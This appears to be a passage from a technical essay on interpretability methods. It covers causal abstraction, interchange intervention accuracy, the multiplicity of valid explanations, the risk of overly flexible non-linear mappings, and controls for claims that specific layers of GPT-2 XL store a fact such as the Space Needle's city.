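A researcher can require more than an effect by stating in advance what the network is supposed to compute. In *causal abstraction*, this statement is a simple causal model, called the high-level model, in which each variable corresponds to a part of the network's activations. The network implements the model if changing a variable in the model always has the same consequences as changing the corresponding activations.

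For the Space Needle, the high-level model could have one internal variable, City. The subject determines City, which determines the answers to questions about the city or the country but does not affect answers about the architect. To test this, the experimenter takes the activations that supposedly encode City from a run on the Eiffel Tower and inserts them into runs on prompts about the Space Needle. The high-level model predicts "Paris" for the city, "France" for the country and no change for the architect. Such an exchange is an *interchange intervention*, and the share of exchanges in which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

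Causal tracing tests only whether restoring the subject's original activation makes the right answer more probable. Many different high-level models predict this increase, including one in which the activation only marks the end of a landmark's name.

A network can give the correct answer for every input and still fail the stricter test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that correctly answers all four of its possible inputs, each a pair of true or false values. The high-level model has two internal variables. For each variable, the value from any of the four inputs can be swapped into a run on any of the four, which makes 32 exchanges in total. Six of them give the wrong result, so the network's accuracy on this test is 81.25%.

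Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that has learnt to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, "same" or "different". The proposed algorithm checks each pair separately, then compares the two results. Earlier work had found no sets of neurons that corresponded to the two intermediate results. The network matched the algorithm when researchers rotated the activation space so that a variable could correspond to a direction involving many neurons.

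Finding such a direction for the Space Needle's city would still locate the city only in the activations. To get closer to the weights, a researcher could look for the layers where City first appears. If exchanging City works after layer 20 but no set of directions works before layer 10, something between those layers derives the city from the name. That would support storage there more directly than a tracing peak does, provided the search before layer 10 was thorough.

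### When several explanations pass

More than one explanation can pass the stricter test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every subnetwork. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions. Both passed, each with several perfect mappings to the network, for a total of 159.

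XOR may allow many explanations because it has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added. They found some support for this, since networks trained on several logic gates at once allowed fewer explanations. But widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale has to show why.

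The other, pragmatic reply is that several explanations are acceptable if each helps to predict and control the network. Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on these grounds. This is enough for steering a model, but not for a claim about storage. If two perfect mappings put the Space Needle's city in different places, either the network stores it in both or the test can't identify where it is stored.

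### When the mapping does the work

A test of causal abstraction also depends on how freely a researcher may translate between activations and high-level variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few assumptions, an unrestricted translation can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that some activation exists for every possible output. A sufficiently complicated translation can then identify the input from the activation, work out what the algorithm would answer, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. Because the translation itself carries out the algorithm, the match can be perfect even if the network doesn't use the algorithm at all.

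Sutter and colleagues showed that such translations can be learnt in practice. They used the name task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear translation, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

The best reply is to test whether the translation generalises. The proof shows only that a perfect translation exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. When they tested a learnt translation on names that weren't in its training data, accuracy was low. Testing it on new sentences with familiar names hadn't exposed the problem, so the held-out examples need to include new names. For facts, a researcher should find the directions for City with one set of landmarks and test them on others.

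Another option is to restrict the translation to linear maps, and Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a stated class of translations. They report that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, but most studies have looked only for linear ones, which weakens this as support for the restriction. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the accuracy of linear translations roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task during training but sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear translation may contribute some of the accuracy itself. They also say they can't formally justify the intuition that linear maps are the right ones.

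### How many units and which prompts

The result of a localisation study can also depend on how many components it allows. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, asked whether a small set of components makes code models prefer Python. Their score, which ranges from −1 to 1, was the probability of tokens typical of Rust, C# or PHP minus that of tokens typical of Python. For each of five base models and three languages, they ranked attention heads and MLP modules by the effect of removing them, kept the top 12 or the top 40, and searched among these for a smaller circuit. They then copied the circuit's activations from a prompt in the other language into a Python prompt and compared the resulting shift in the score with the shift from 30 random sets of the same size.

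With a limit of 12 components, only 1 of the 15 combinations gave a circuit that moved the score towards the other language and clearly beat the random sets. With a limit of 40, 6 did. A study using the smaller limit could conclude that the preference isn't localised, while one using the larger limit could conclude that it sometimes is. But only two of the six circuits had strong effects. The other four had effects that were statistically detectable but of little importance: they shifted the score by less than 0.07, compared with the models' scores of about −0.7 to −0.9 on the Python prompts.

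The choice of prompts mattered even more. When each prompt ended with a tag naming the language, the score differed by about 1.6 between Python prompts and their counterparts. With ordinary code, where the next token often doesn't reveal the language, the difference was about 0.01. Kumar and colleagues found no circuit with the ordinary-code prompts, but there was hardly any preference that a circuit could change.

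Kumar and colleagues recommend reporting localisation as a curve over the number of components. For causal tracing, the curve would show how much of the answer returns when an experimenter restores one MLP module, then three, ten or twenty. Factual recall differs from a preference for Python, but the tracing result also depends on how many modules the experimenter restores, as the comparison of single modules with groups of ten showed.

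### Controls for a storage claim

Each of these controls rules out a particular way of mistaking an effect for storage:

| Control | Error it excludes |
|---|---|
| Equally strong interventions on other sites of the same size | crediting one site with an effect that many sites can produce |
| Restoring and removing, for single components and for groups | missing components that have a substitute or work only together |
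| Separate results for each fact | taking an average over many facts for the location of one |
| Varied phrasings, and questions about related and unrelated properties | taking the processing of one sentence for the fact |
| Activations within their normal range | taking a pathway that only the intervention opens for the usual one |
| Exchanging weights as well as activations | taking a place the information passes through for the place that holds it |

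An experimenter could use the matched comparison to test the claim that the MLP modules in layers 13 to 22 of GPT-2 XL store the Space Needle's location. They would restore ten consecutive MLP modules in other layers, ten scattered MLP modules and ten attention modules, then repeat this with smaller and larger groups. Large effects from many of these groups would count against a special role for layers 13 to 22.

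To test removal, the experimenter would start from the clean run and replace the outputs of the ten modules at "le" with those from a run on another landmark. If the model still answered "Seattle", it could get the city from somewhere else. Replacing the outputs of all the other MLP modules instead would show whether the ten are enough without them. The results should be for the Space Needle itself, because its peak may be in a different place from the peak of the average over 1,000 facts. The experimenter should also repeat the test enough times to show that the Space Needle's curve is stable.

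The experimenter needs to vary the words before the name as well as those after it, as in "Tourists who visit the Space Needle are in the city of", because later words can't alter the activations at "le". Questions about the country and the architect would show whether the modules supply the city or a general description of the tower.

Using another landmark instead of noise keeps the inserted activations close to normal, but the mixture of two runs can still be unusual. When Kumar and colleagues copied 40 components from C# prompts into a Python prompt in CodeLlama-7B, the model's preference for Python increased by 0.43. They attribute this to late-layer activations appearing in a context where the network never produces them. For the Space Needle, the experimenter should therefore also check the later layers, for instance with Liu and Chen's test.

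None of these steps changes a weight, so they can't distinguish layers that hold the city from layers that only convert it into a usable form. One way to distinguish them is to train one of two copies of a model on a new fact, such as the city of an invented tower, without restricting which weights may change. The experimenter then moves the weight changes in layers 13 to 22 into the untrained copy. If that copy now gives the city across varied phrasings of the prompt, but doesn't when given all the other changes instead, the fact is in those layers. This test is harder to apply to the Space Needle, because every available copy of GPT-2 XL has already learnt where it is, and a short round of extra training may not put a fact where the original training would have.
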